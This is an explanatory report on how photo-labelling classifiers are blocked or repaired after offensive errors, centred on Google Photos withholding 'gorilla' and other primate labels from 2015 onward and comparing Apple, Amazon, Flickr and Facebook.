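# Disabling or repairing a classifier label: incentives, validation cost and the persistence of blocklists

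## How photo software labels images, and how a label is disabled or repaired

Photo software labels pictures with words such as "dog" or "beach" so that people can search their collections without sorting them by hand. The labels come from a classifier, a model that scores how well each label fits an image. Some of the classifier's mistakes insult or endanger the people in the picture. The company that runs the software can repair such a fault by changing the model, its data or the rule that turns scores into labels until the output is right often enough to show. It can also disable (or block) the label, which stops the word from appearing but leaves the model unchanged.

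Google faced this choice in April 2020, when its online labelling service, Cloud Vision, labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a hand-held thermometer as "gun". It labelled the same picture "monocular" when the hand had a salmon-coloured overlay. Kayser-Bril's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that the "gun" label was gone from the picture three days later, and that Google said it had "adjusted the confidence scores" for firearms. Cloud Vision could still label real guns, so this was a repair, though a modest one. In 2015, when Google Photos labelled Black people "gorillas", Google instead disabled the label. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) found the block's effect unchanged eight years later.

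### From photo to search result

The network behind photo search on Apple's devices covers more than a thousand labels. Apple's *Understanding Images in Vision Framework* (2019), a talk for app developers, explains that the network gives every photo a score between 0 and 1 for each label. The scores are independent, so a photo of a dog on a beach can score high for both "dog" and "beach", and the scores do not add up to 1. A 0.6 for "dog" is not comparable with a 0.6 for "beach", so each label needs its own threshold, the score above which the software applies it.

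Other services start with a single default threshold. AWS's *DetectLabels*, the manual for Amazon's commercial labelling service, gives a default of 55%, which customers can change. Its sample picture of a coast scores 98.5% for "lighthouse", 79.2% for "rock" and 75.1% for "sea", so the service returns all three labels. At a threshold of 80%, it would return only "lighthouse". The service also returns broader "parent" labels, such as "vehicle" and "transportation" for a car.

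A label's word may be tied to an identifier. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) explains that when Google launched photo search in 2013, it gave each label a code from its database of things in the world. "Jaguar" the animal and "Jaguar" the car maker had different codes, so blocking the animal's code would not affect the cars, while blocking the typed word would affect both.

The software then indexes the labels that pass their thresholds. In the sample program that accompanies Apple's *Classifying images for categorization and search*, a search returns the photos whose stored labels include the typed word, without analysing the pictures again. Finished products offer more flexible search. Apple's article on the 2022 version of its photo software, for example, describes one that accepts synonyms of its labels and, when a word matches nothing, suggests the nearest one that does. The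 labels also help to choose pictures for Memories, the automatic slideshows in Apple's Photos app, so a wrong label can affect more than search results.

### False positives and misses

A false positive occurs when the software applies a label that does not fit the image, and a miss occurs when it fails to apply one that does. The table below uses invented figures for a collection of one million photos, 200 of which show a gun, but the pattern is typical of a rare label.

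| Threshold for "gun" | Guns labelled | Guns missed | False positives | Share of "gun" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 190 | 10 | 5,000 | 3.7% |
| 0.80 | 160 | 40 | 500 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 60 | 140 | 3 | 95% |

At a threshold of 0.50 the classifier finds nearly every gun and errs on only one in 200 of the other photos. Even so, fewer than four in a hundred of its "gun" labels are right, because photos without a gun outnumber photos with one by about 5,000 to 1. The last column is the classifier's precision. If *p* is the share of photos that show a gun, *r* the share of those that get the label (the recall) and *f* the share of other photos that get it wrongly, then

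precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For the top row, *p* is 0.0002, *r* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.005, so 3.7% of the labels are right. When *p* is this small, most of the labels are right only if *f* is even smaller.

Raising the threshold cuts the false positives to three but leaves 140 of the 200 guns unlabeled. This happens because the two groups' scores overlap. A thermometer in a raised hand may score 0.9 and a gun half out of the frame 0.6, so no threshold classifies both correctly. Only a change to the model can alter the order of the scores. Apple showed developers the same effect with motorcycles. A low threshold also returned mopeds, and a high one returned only motorcycles but far fewer of them.

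Users uploaded more than 6 billion pictures a day to Google Photos, according to *Ask Photos* (Selier, 2024). At that volume, even the bottom row's three false positives per million would amount to about 18,000 a day. The table also counts all errors equally, so labeling three hair dryers as guns counts the same as labeling three thermometers in dark-skinned hands as guns.

### Where a block can sit

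Companies drop some labels before releasing a product. Rosenberg wrote that Google began in 2013 with about 2,000 candidates and launched with the 1,100 most precise. Apple left out classes that people might find "controversial or offensive", along with all occupations. A company can block a label already in use at any of several later points, and what still works depends on which point it chooses.

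Software can remove a label at the model's output, and Amazon offers this as a setting. Customers can exclude individual labels or, as AWS's *GeneralLabelsSettings* specifies, whole categories. Every feature that reads the output loses the label at once, but labels stored before the change stay in the index until someone clears them. Broader labels are separate entries, so a filter on "gorilla" alone would leave "mammal" and "animal" in place, and those can do the same harm. Kayser-Bril reported in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that an iPhone had filed a picture of dark-skinned characters under "Animal", and that Google's service had labelled it "Mammal".

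Deleting a stored label from the index affects old photos as well as new ones, but it doesn't change features that use the model's scores directly. Part of the search may also be unaffected. Facebook's account of its photo search describes an index that stores labels together with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise what a picture contains. Removing a label from such an index leaves the embedding, which a query can still match.

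The software can keep a label for search but stop showing it as a caption or album title. Users then won't come across an insulting label unprompted, but anyone who searches for the word will still get the wrong photo.

A product can disable a label **in the search words** by keeping a blocklist, a list of words for which it returns nothing, whatever the model computes. The photos keep their labels, and users can still find them with other words. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) found signs of such a list. Searches for capuchins worked unless the tester added the word "monkey", and some of the apes in a test set turned up under "forest" or "zoo". Google confirmed to the magazine that it had blocked "gorilla" in both searches and image tags, which are two of these places.

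In all four cases the model still produces the score, so the fault returns if someone lifts the block. Outsiders cannot easily tell the four apart, because an empty result page looks the same whether the company blocked the word, set a very high threshold or never had the label.

### Repairs and what they can break

When an error is caused by a gap in the training data, adding new data is the repair that comes closest to fixing the source. Kayser-Bril notes that most vision systems had learned from very few pictures of hand-held thermometers. Apple describes how it fills such gaps before a release. Its engineers search large unlabelled collections for pictures like those the model got wrong, including the ones that are hardest for it to classify. Annotators check the labels, and the pictures then go into both the training set and the test set, so that a later version that reintroduces the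 error will fail the test.

Retraining also changes the results for photos that had nothing to do with the fault. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting values. Both were right on 78.3% of a standard set of test images, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the set. If the disagreements split evenly, the new copy mislabels about 5.2% of all the images after the old copy had labelled them correctly. The researchers write that "every new mistake on your old photos feels like a step backward", and users notice such mistakes more than they notice average accuracy.

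Yan and colleagues partly remedied this by penalising the new model for departing from the old one, most heavily on images the old one had got right. In one test, this cut the share of newly mislabelled images from 6.4% to 2.4% and barely changed overall accuracy. How far the damage can spread depends on the system's design. Apple's software runs many features on one shared network, with a small add-on for each task. Retraining an add-on affects its own task, while retraining the shared network can disturb all of them.

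Changing a threshold is quicker and affects only one label, but it causes the misses shown in the table above. A customer who used the "gun" label to screen uploads would get those misses without having asked for the change. A strict enough setting blocks the label entirely. Apple's tools, for example, let a developer require a minimum precision at a given recall, and if no threshold for a label meets that requirement, the filter removes the label from every result.

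A company can also change the set of labels, by merging two that the model confuses or replacing a risky one with a vaguer one. According to VentureBeat, Google's Cloud Vision stopped labelling people "man" or "woman" in 2020 and began to return "person" instead. Programs that look for the old label then stop working, and even a minor change can cause this. AWS moved "Cell Phone" out of its main list and made it an alias of "Mobile Phone", so software that checked only the main list for "Cell Phone" would no longer find it. Merging also does little to fix an insulting label, because "ape" on a photo of a person is no better than "gorilla".

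The last common repair, conditional suppression, adds a second model that checks for people, and the software hides the risky label if a person may be in the picture. This would have caught at least one known case, because Apple's software had labeled the picture that Kayser-Bril examined "People" as well as "Animal". Apple already uses the same arrangement in Memories, where separate classifiers keep out receipts and documents. The rule also hides some correct labels, so a search for gorillas would miss a photo of one beside a zookeeper. It fails whenever the second model misses the person. Poor light or an odd angle could easily cause both models to err on the same photo, so multiplying their separate error rates would underestimate how often the combination fails.

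### Search without a label list

Newer products increasingly use open-vocabulary search, which accepts any phrase rather than only those on a fixed list of labels. The best-known model for this is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The system encodes every image in advance, encodes the phrase when someone types it, and returns the images whose embeddings are closest to the phrase's, ranked by cosine similarity (a measure of the angle between two embeddings).

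Such a system ranks pictures without deciding whether a word applies to them. Without a cut-off, every query returns something, even one for an animal that isn't in the collection, and the closest match may be a picture of a person. A cut-off is hard to set because CLIP gives a positive similarity score even to unrelated images and text. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) points out that a score means little until it is compared with the scores of pairs that do not match.

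Blocking also gets harder because there is no "gorilla" entry to delete from the output or the index. Developers can block only the search words or the final display, and a blocklist cannot include every way of describing a gorilla.

How to repair a label depends largely on whether the error lies with the images or with the label's text. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026), a study of historical photo archives, separates two causes of failed searches: in some categories the images do not cluster together, while in others they do, but the embedding of the category's name is not near them. The second fault seems easier to fix, since an engineer can reword the query behind the scenes without changing the stored images.

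Replacing a faulty image encoder normally means encoding the whole collection again, because embeddings from two separately trained models are not comparable. Yang, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *VIBRA*, estimate that this takes hundreds of hours of graphics-processor time for billions of items. Their method avoids re-encoding by retraining only the encoder that handles queries, with several models combined as its teacher. It put the right item first up to 18 percentage points more often than the old model did. If all the teachers rank the same wrong item above the right one, however, no weighting of them corrects the mistake, so the method could leave some offensive errors in place.

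Google Photos now runs its ordinary search alongside a newer one, Ask Photos. The ordinary search began to accept descriptive phrases in September 2024, as Aspinall (2024) announced in *Improved search in Google Photos*. In Ask Photos, Google's Gemini models turn a question into a search and then examine the pictures it finds. A plain query such as "dog" gets a page of results at once, while Gemini keeps working on harder ones, according to Google's help page, *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*. Tom's Guide's *Google caves, lets people search Google Photos without AI* reported that Google has been rolling out a switch between the two since March 2026.

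A block therefore has to cover both classic search and Ask Photos. In January 2026 Google was testing a version that automatically passes a classic search with no results to Ask Photos, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos might finally fix its most annoying search problem* (2026). If the blocklist works by returning no results, that version could let searches for blocked words through to Ask Photos unless Google applies the same list there. Selier mentions "layers of safeguards" in Ask Photos without describing them.

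## Google Photos and the gorilla label, 2015 to 2026

Google released Photos as a stand-alone app in May 2015. At the company's developer conference, executives used it to find landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower and particular breeds of dog. It was less reliable in ordinary use. The New York Times (2015) reported that it mistook dogs for horses and clocks for hubcaps, and labelled the reporter's picture of a friend's bloody elbow "food". Like most technology companies, Google released products expecting users to run into faults that engineers would then fix.

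### June 2015: the complaint and the removal

On Sunday 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, posted a screenshot on Twitter showing that Google Photos had sorted pictures of a friend into a group called "Gorillas". Alciné and the friend are both Black. He told The New York Times that he had expected a public post to get a faster fix than waiting for the company to respond.

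Accounts of the pictures differ. Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, writes that the folder held more than 80 photos, all of the friend, which Alciné had taken at a concert in Prospect Park nearly a year earlier. Reports from 2015 describe pictures of the two together. In tweets reproduced in Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces*, Alciné wrote that the software was doing this only with photos he had with her. In both accounts, the errors clustered on one person. Photos of one person at one concert show the same face and outfit in similar light, so a classifier that gets one wrong will probably get many wrong. The count is therefore a poor guide to how often the app made the same mistake with other people.

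Yonatan Zunger, then Google's chief architect for social products, replied within 90 minutes. He called the error "100% not OK", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, and said it was high on his list of bugs "you 'never' want to see happen". He asked Alciné for permission to examine his account data, handed the case to the Photos team and posted updates in the same thread.

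The team's first fix only partly worked. Zunger wrote that the app should no longer make groups under that label and that searches were "mostly fixed", but that they could still turn up photos in which the software had failed to recognise a face.

That detail suggests that the fix withheld the "gorilla" label from any photo in which the software had found a face. This conditional suppression failed whenever the face detector missed the person.

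Google then dropped the condition and removed the label from every photo. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on harm from AI systems, Google did this because its first fix had failed. The removal covered nearly everything to do with gorillas, including the label and the ability to search for the word. The New York Times described it as temporary.

Zunger also promised two kinds of longer-term fix. Google would work out which words to be careful about in photos of people, and he noted that this list would depend on the language, presumably because a word that is a slur in one may be harmless in another. Google would also improve its image recognition, including "better recognition of dark-skinned faces". Together, a list of risky words and a detector good enough to show when to withhold them would have amounted to a sounder version of the fix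 that had just failed. Google could then have let the label return for actual gorillas.

### Wired's tests in 2018

More than two years later, Wired checked whether the label had returned. Its main test used a collection of 40,000 images, many of them showing animals. Google Photos found pandas, poodles and many other animals, but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked well.

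A weak classifier does not easily explain those results. Software that can identify orangutans, which are great apes like gorillas, and baboons, which are monkeys, should find at least a few of the chimpanzees. The searches for capuchins and colobuses are stronger evidence, because they failed only when the tester added "monkey". The app had evidently recognised these animals, so the added word must have triggered the failure.

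Google could have done this in two ways. It may have kept a list of forbidden search words, so that any query containing "monkey" returned nothing. Or the search may have required photos to match every word in the query, in which case deleting the label "monkey" from the photos would have had the same effect. The capuchin result is consistent with both, but Google's answer to the magazine largely settled the question. The company confirmed that it blocked "gorilla" in searches and image tags, and said that it now blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" too. It did not say when it had added those three words.

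Wired found some apes by searching for words such as "forest" and "zoo". These photos came from a separate set of 20 pictures of chimpanzees and gorillas, and the rest of that set was difficult to find. Users could therefore get around the block for some pictures by remembering where they were taken, which is close to the manual sorting the app was meant to replace.

In a third test, the magazine uploaded more than 10,000 pictures from face-recognition research to see how the app handled people. A search for "African american" returned only a picture of a grazing antelope. Searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs of people, sorted correctly by gender but not by race. Only "afro" and "African" seemed to favour people with darker skin, and they did so unevenly.

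None of these tests could show whether the original fault was still there. A tester would have to upload pictures of Black people and look for the label "gorilla", but the block prevented that label from appearing on anything. The search page would have looked the same whether the classifier had improved greatly since 2015 or hardly at all.

### The wider block of 2023

The New York Times repeated the exercise in May 2023 with a much smaller collection of 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos and did well on most other animals. It found no gorillas and returned nothing for baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection contained all of them.

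| Search word | Wired, 2018 | The New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| gorilla | nothing | nothing |
| chimpanzee | nothing | nothing |
| monkey | nothing | nothing |
| baboon | found | nothing |
| orangutan | found | nothing |
| gibbon, marmoset | found | no result reported |
| capuchin, colobus | found, unless "monkey" was added | no result reported |
| lemur | no result reported | found |

Two words that worked in 2018 no longer did, and no word that failed then now worked. With only 44 images, one failed search could be an ordinary miss, but five failures among closely related animals are unlikely to be chance when the same app finds kangaroos. Michael Marconi, a Google spokesman, confirmed to the newspaper that the company had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape.

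That description is broader than the four words found blocked in 2018. Gibbons are apes, and marmosets, capuchins and colobuses are monkeys, so the block presumably covered them too. Lemurs are primates but neither monkeys nor apes, which may explain why the search for them was the only primate search that succeeded. In the five years between the tests, Google moved from blocking particular words to blocking a whole group of animals.

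Google has not explained why it extended the block to other labels. One likely reason is that a classifier's scores for similar animals tend to rise together, so a photo of a person that scores high for "gorilla" will often score fairly high for "chimpanzee" and "orangutan" too. If engineers hide only "gorilla", the app can still show one of the other labels, which is the same insult to the person in the picture.

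People at Google also had more recent evidence of the danger. A person who worked there at the time told the newspaper that, years after the Photos incident, the company's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. Google fixed the error before customers had the product.

Google was working on recognition over the same period, and Marconi said it had improved its technology by working with experts and "diversifying our image datasets". Users could not see the result in Photos because Google never restored the primate labels, even for a trial.

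### The arguments for and against keeping the block

Marconi said the company's reason was that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident, co-founded its Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team, had left the company by the time she spoke to the newspaper. She had supported removing the label "at least for a while". She weighed how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of repeating a racist stereotype. She added that Google's services have billions of users, so even a fault that affects one user in a billion will come to light, and a single case can have large social effects.

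Weighing the label's benefit against its potential harm favours blocking the word "gorilla". Few people have photos of gorillas, and those who do can search for "zoo" or scroll to the date of the visit. An error, however, repeats a centuries-old racist comparison of Black people to apes, and the harm falls heavily on the few people affected.

In *Commercially Encoded Perspectives, Communally Decoded Intent*, Alciné (2025) writes that he had to hide his friend's identity for two years after his post, and that he moved from New York to California. Much of this seems to have resulted from the public attention, not only from the label. Still, an estimate of harm that counts only the moment someone sees the label would be too low.

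Mitchell's argument is weaker as a defence of what the block became. The block also covers "monkey", a much more common search than "gorilla" for anyone with pictures from a zoo or a holiday, so users lost more as the block widened. The risk depends on how often the classifier makes the mistake, and that rate should have fallen if Google's work on its data succeeded. Mitchell had endorsed a temporary removal, but Marconi's phrase, as the newspaper quoted it, included no date for a review and no error rate at which the block would no longer be justified.

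Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University who studies bias in vision systems, objected on different grounds. He suspected that Google could by then tell primates from people and was holding the feature back because another error would damage its reputation. He worried more about the technology's other uses, asking, "How can we trust this software for other scenarios?" The newspaper noted that computer vision was already in use in settings such as home cameras, cars and police searches. Blocking a word in a photo app does not fix a system that makes errors about dark-skinned people in one of those settings.

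Mitchell was judging whether one product should show one label, while Ordóñez was asking whether the company had corrected the underlying weakness in its classifier. A person could accept Mitchell's answer and still want evidence on Ordóñez's question. Google could have met both concerns by keeping the label hidden and publishing how often its current classifier confuses people with apes, broken down by skin tone.

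Alciné was dismayed to learn in 2023 that the problem was still not fully solved. He told the newspaper that society puts too much trust in technology and that he would "forever have no faith in this A.I." He took the block as a sign that Google had failed to fix the error that had insulted him, and he could not tell from outside the company whether he was right. Google's comparison of benefit and harm may leave out this loss of trust.

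### The dispute over the cause

People who worked at Google disagree about what caused the error, which partly determines whether the company could have repaired the label quickly. Two former employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times in 2023 that the training collection contained too few photos of Black people, so the classifier confused darker-skinned faces with gorillas. They also said that Google had not asked enough employees to test the feature before launch. Alciné had suspected the data from the start, and in one of his first tweets he asked what sample images Google had collected to produce such a result.

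Zunger gave a different account. In 2015 he wrote on Twitter that obscured faces can cause recognition errors, and so can the "different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, he added that Google "used to have a problem" with its software labelling people of every race as dogs, for similar reasons. About two years later, after leaving Google, he wrote in an essay that the training data had included a wide range of people of all races, and that the system had also labelled white people as dogs and seals.

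The two accounts of the training data can both be true, since a collection could include "a wide range" of people but only a small number of Black people. Zunger was contrasting Google's data with that of an HP webcam whose training faces, he wrote, had all been white. Google's collection could be much better than that and still have too few dark-skinned faces. Neither Zunger nor the former employees, whom the newspaper did not name, gave proportions.

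The evidence that white people were labelled as dogs and seals is weaker than the evidence for the gorilla label. Alciné published a screenshot, and Google accepted that it was genuine and apologised. The only source for the errors with white people is Zunger, who had been a technical leader for the products concerned and so had a reason to prefer an explanation other than careless data collection. In his favour, he mentioned the dogs publicly within days of the incident, so he did not come up with the point years later.

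No screenshot of a white person labelled "seal" seems to have circulated. Users may have seen such labels and found them merely funny, so that no journalist thought them worth a story, or the errors may have occurred mainly in blurred pictures or in versions Google never released. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because funny software mistakes spread easily online, and Google's press office would have had good reason to point to these errors in June 2015, when the company was facing accusations of racism.

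Zunger's phrase "used to" also suggests this. If Google had already fixed the mislabeling of people as dogs by June 2015, its staff had noticed and corrected an error that affected people of all races, while an error that affected Black people reached the public. That would support the former employees' complaint about testing, whatever caused the errors.

More testers might still have missed the error. Kayser-Bril found that Black workers held a low single-digit percentage of technical and management roles at Google, even after some years of growth. If 2% of testers were Black, a trial with 500 employees would include about ten Black people. Alciné said the app made the mistake only in pictures with one particular friend. Ten people's photo collections could easily include no pictures that triggered the error, so Google would have had to recruit testers or gather test pictures with this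 risk in mind.

Google has not published how often the app labelled photos of white people "seal" or photos of Black people "gorilla", and the likely cause of the errors depends on those rates. If each error had occurred in one in a million photos of the group concerned, a shortage of Black faces in the training data would explain little, because both groups would have fared equally badly. If the "gorilla" rate had instead been one in a thousand, that shortage would be a natural explanation, and so would poor handling of contrast in darker pictures.

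Other evidence suggests that photo software can mistake people of any skin colour for animals and still do so more readily when the skin is dark. When Kayser-Bril looked into a similar fault in Apple's photo software, a white colleague told him that it had labelled her children "Animal". Yet a slight change to the picture he was examining, which showed characters with dark skin, made the label disappear.

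Kayser-Bril lists further possible causes for such results at both companies. The people who tagged the training images may have used racist labels on purpose, or the engineers may not have optimised their models for fairness. He concludes that nobody can identify the precise cause without an independent audit, and the same is true of the 2015 fault. Google's later conduct suggests that the company saw a shortage in its data. Besides the diversified image collections that Marconi mentioned, it set out in 2019 to add more dark-skinned people to the data behind a face-recognition feature for Android phones. Contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students for the scans, and Google executives called the incident "very disturbing".

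In his 2025 essay, Alciné argues that collecting enough data to satisfy a company's internal checks does not remove older assumptions from the technology. He is responding to some public figures, themselves people of colour, who, he recalls, defended Google by saying that it took care to include "diverse people". He writes that photography developed around white skin, and quotes Earl Kage, a former research manager at Kodak, who said that black flesh was never "addressed as a serious problem at the time".

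Zunger had conceded in his own essay that the standards for a good image still favour white faces. If cameras and photographers render dark skin in less detail, a collection with equal numbers of Black and white people will still contain less usable information about the Black people. The two men disagree about how much blame Google deserves, but they describe much the same mechanism.

If the classifier had too few training pictures, the repair is to add more. If the problem was poor contrast, developers can process dark images better before classifying them, or choose training photos that cover difficult light. Neither repair would eliminate the errors, because people resemble other apes and some photos will always be ambiguous. Training a classifier only to get as many labels right as possible also counts every error equally, and labelled photos don't show that "gorilla" is a worse mistake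 than "seal". Developers have to add that information, either by penalising some errors more heavily in training or by blocking certain words whenever the picture might show a person. Zunger's promised list of words to be careful about was an example of the second approach.

The complaint about testing is the best supported, since the error reached the public within weeks of the launch and a user found it by opening a folder. The training data probably included too few Black faces, given two insiders' accounts and Google's later efforts to widen its data. Zunger's evidence makes it likely that the app sometimes mistook people of every race for animals, but does not show that this happened equally often for each race.

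### The label in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of primate searches in Google Photos since May 2023. Marconi's statement from that month is Google's latest known comment on the block. The label may still be missing in 2026, but the evidence for that is more than three years old.

Search in Google Photos has changed a great deal since then. When Google opened Ask Photos to more users in the United States, it included the classic search to supply the first results. If the classic index still lacked primate labels, a search for "gorilla" would at first return nothing, as before. Any later results would depend on whether Gemini then examined the pictures itself and whether Google had configured it to avoid the word.

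Recent complaints about failed monkey searches in Google Photos do not show that the old block on the word is still in place, because users report trouble finding many other kinds of photos too. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports users saying that Ask Photos often struggles with simple tasks such as finding a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The same users have trouble with many other searches, including searches for text inside an image, which had worked before. Android Authority's *If Google Photos search feels worse lately, try this simple fix* (2026) describes similar frustration among people looking for specific pictures of many kinds.

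They also do not show that the block has gone. Google still seems to refuse some searches. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported that a user found in August 2026 that words for cannabis failed in both Ask Photos and the classic search. For primates, a small test could settle much of the question. A tester would upload clear pictures of gorillas, baboons and capuchins, along with lemurs and kangaroos for comparison, and search for each animal with Ask Photos switched on and then off. If both modes found the kangaroos and neither found the gorillas, a block would be the likely explanation. Comparing results for "capuchin" and "capuchin monkey", as Wired did in 2018, would help to show whether the block still depended on the word used.

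## How other products handled the same error

Google Photos returned nothing for "gorilla", but when Wired tested several other Google products in 2018, some recognised the animal. Cloud Vision, the labelling service Google sells to developers, recognised gorillas, and so did Google Assistant. Google Lens, which identifies what a phone's camera is pointed at, did not.

### Google's other products in 2018

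Google therefore had software that could recognise a gorilla, so Lens probably lacked the label because Google had chosen to withhold it, as the company confirmed it had done in Photos. A Gizmodo opinion piece described the company as "censoring Lens".

The results are much weaker evidence about the original error, since a classifier can be good at finding gorillas and still mistake people for them. Suppose two classifiers each find 95 of every 100 gorillas, but one mislabels one in 10 million photos of people as gorillas and the other mislabels one in 10,000. Both would do equally well in a test on gorillas. With a million photos of people a day, the first would make this offensive error about once every ten days and the second about 100 times a day.

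When Kayser-Bril later ran several cartoon characters through Cloud Vision, darkening their skin usually changed the label from a human one to an animal one. Tracy Frey, one of Google's directors for responsible AI, called the result "unacceptable" and said that several teams were investigating. The test shows that a service can label gorillas and still have trouble with dark skin, but it doesn't give an error rate for real people, because cartoons are unlike the photos that most customers upload.

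Mistakes in Cloud Vision and Photos also reach different people. Cloud Vision returns labels and scores to a developer, who decides how to use them, so a wrong label reaches the public only through another company's product. Photos automatically labels whole private collections, and the person who finds a mistake is often in the picture or close to someone who is. That difference could explain why Google blocked the label in Photos but left it in Cloud Vision.

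That explanation fits Assistant and Lens less well, since both were consumer products. Perhaps different teams made different decisions, or Google overlooked Assistant. Outsiders don't know whether the products shared a model, so the comparison cannot show that Photos would have done as well as Cloud Vision without the block. Google now advertises Lens as a way to identify plants and animals, but its example is a dog in the park, which doesn't show whether Lens identifies gorillas.

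### Apple, Amazon and Microsoft

Apple never had a public scandal over the word "gorilla", but its software has much the same gap. The New York Times ran its 2023 searches on Apple Photos too, and the app found particular animals accurately, except for most primates. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) repeats the newspaper's finding that a search for "gorilla" did return photos containing the word itself, such as a picture of Gorilla Tape.

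If Apple had kept "gorilla" on a blocklist of search words, the search would not have returned even the tape. Apple's software evidently accepted the word but matched it only to text it had read from the photos. So the gap was probably in the labels. Either Apple's classifier had no label for gorillas, or the software removed the label before the search could use it.

PetaPixel assumes that Apple turned the ability off for fear of labelling a person as an animal. Apple may instead have left primates out from the start, since it told developers in 2019 that it had dropped classes people might find offensive before releasing its classifier. In that case, there would have been no label to block or repair. Apple declined to comment on the 2023 report and has confirmed neither explanation.

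The gap was at least three and a half years old by then. In October 2019 an iPhone owner reported on Apple's support forum that searching their photos for "monkey" found nothing, although searching for "animals" brought up the monkeys (*Can't find monkeys in photos on my device*, 2019). The post also lists things the search could find, including cars, doors, windows, dogs and trees. The thread closed without a reply.

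The user's complaint fits the explanation that the specific label was missing, though a single complaint can't confirm it. The software had labelled the monkeys "animal", which gave the user a workaround. Kayser-Bril found the same label on dark-skinned characters on an iPhone. Leaving out "monkey" therefore protects people from that word but not from "animal". Apple did not answer Kayser-Bril's questions about that case either.

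Amazon Photos labelled animals too broadly, and Microsoft's OneDrive failed to identify any animals, according to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 587*. OneDrive's failure to find gorillas is therefore not evidence that Microsoft blocked the label, because its search could not find cats either. Microsoft's *Find your photos quickly with intelligent searches in OneDrive* suggests searches such as "mountain camping" and "London conference booth", which depend on scenes and places.

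Amazon's result shows that a large company could run a photo service without hiding primates. But the newspaper's test was too small to establish that Amazon had solved the problem. Only some of the few dozen images showed people, and a classifier that mislabels one person in a thousand could make no mistakes on a set that small. Loose labels also tend to raise the risk of mislabeling a person, because software that calls too many things "gorilla" will eventually include one.

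These results are now old. Apple Photos accepted descriptive searches by May 2025, when SamMobile (2025) compared it with Samsung's gallery app. The website PhotoWorkout reports that Amazon added natural-language search in May 2026. Either change could have brought primates back into that company's search results or altered how it keeps them out.

### Flickr and Facebook: errors found in public

Flickr, a photo-sharing site that Yahoo then owned, publicly made the same mistake before Google did. It began tagging users' pictures automatically in early May 2015. Within about two weeks, people had noticed the tags "ape" and "animal" on Corey Deshon's portrait of a Black man named William. The software had also tagged pictures of concentration camps "sport" and "jungle gym".

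Flickr had also tagged a white woman "ape" and "animal", and CNN (2015) took this to mean that skin colour did not appear to affect the tagging. Two pictures are too few to support that conclusion, and the woman was wearing face paint, so the software may have made the same mistake about a white person only because the picture was much stranger. As with Google's "seal" labels, only the error rates for each group could show whether skin colour had an effect.

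By 20 May, according to PetaPixel's *Flickr Fixing 'Racist' Auto-Tagging Feature After Black Man Mislabeled 'Ape'* (2015), the tag "ape" was gone from Deshon's portrait but "animal" was still there. CNN reported a day later that Flickr had corrected both mistakes, though the concentration-camp tags remained. Cult of Mac noted that Flickr kept the tagging system, although some users wanted it gone.

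Removing a tag from one portrait doesn't stop the software from applying it to another. Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging* describes how Flickr removed some tags from the software's lexicon, the set of words it could apply, which blocked them on every picture. The account doesn't name the tags, but if "ape" was among them, Flickr had chosen the remedy that Google would adopt a month later. No follow-up seems to have checked whether "ape" ever returned.

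Flickr also asked users to delete wrong tags, and said the software would learn from each deletion. This could slowly repair the classifier, since every deletion gives engineers a corrected example. But someone has to see the insulting tag first, and the photographer or the person in the picture has to correct it.

Google could have learned from what happened at Flickr. The complaints about Flickr were in the news the month Google released Photos, more than five weeks before Alciné posted his screenshot. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* points out how closely Google's failure resembled Flickr's.

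Facebook's error came six years later, in September 2021, when a prompt from its software asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The Daily Mail had uploaded the video, which showed a white man apparently calling the police on a group of Black men at a birthday celebration, and then officers arresting a Black tenant at his own home. According to Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021), a friend showed the prompt to Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, who posted a screenshot and asked former colleagues to escalate the problem. Facebook apologised the next day.

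The video had been online since June 2020. It is unclear when the prompt first appeared or how many viewers saw it in those 14 months. Alciné found a wrong label in his own collection, whereas Facebook showed its suggestion to people who had no connection with the men in the video. Many of them might have ignored it, or been shocked but not known whom to tell. Getting a response within a day took someone with contacts inside the company.

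TheWrap's *Facebook Apologizes for Automated 'Primates' Label on Video of Black Men* quotes a statement in which Facebook said it had disabled "the entire topic recommendation feature" to investigate the cause and prevent a repeat. Viewers lost the prompts for every topic, including harmless ones, rather than just the offensive label. This was an effective way to stop the insult because nobody at Facebook had to guess which other topics might be offensive on which videos.

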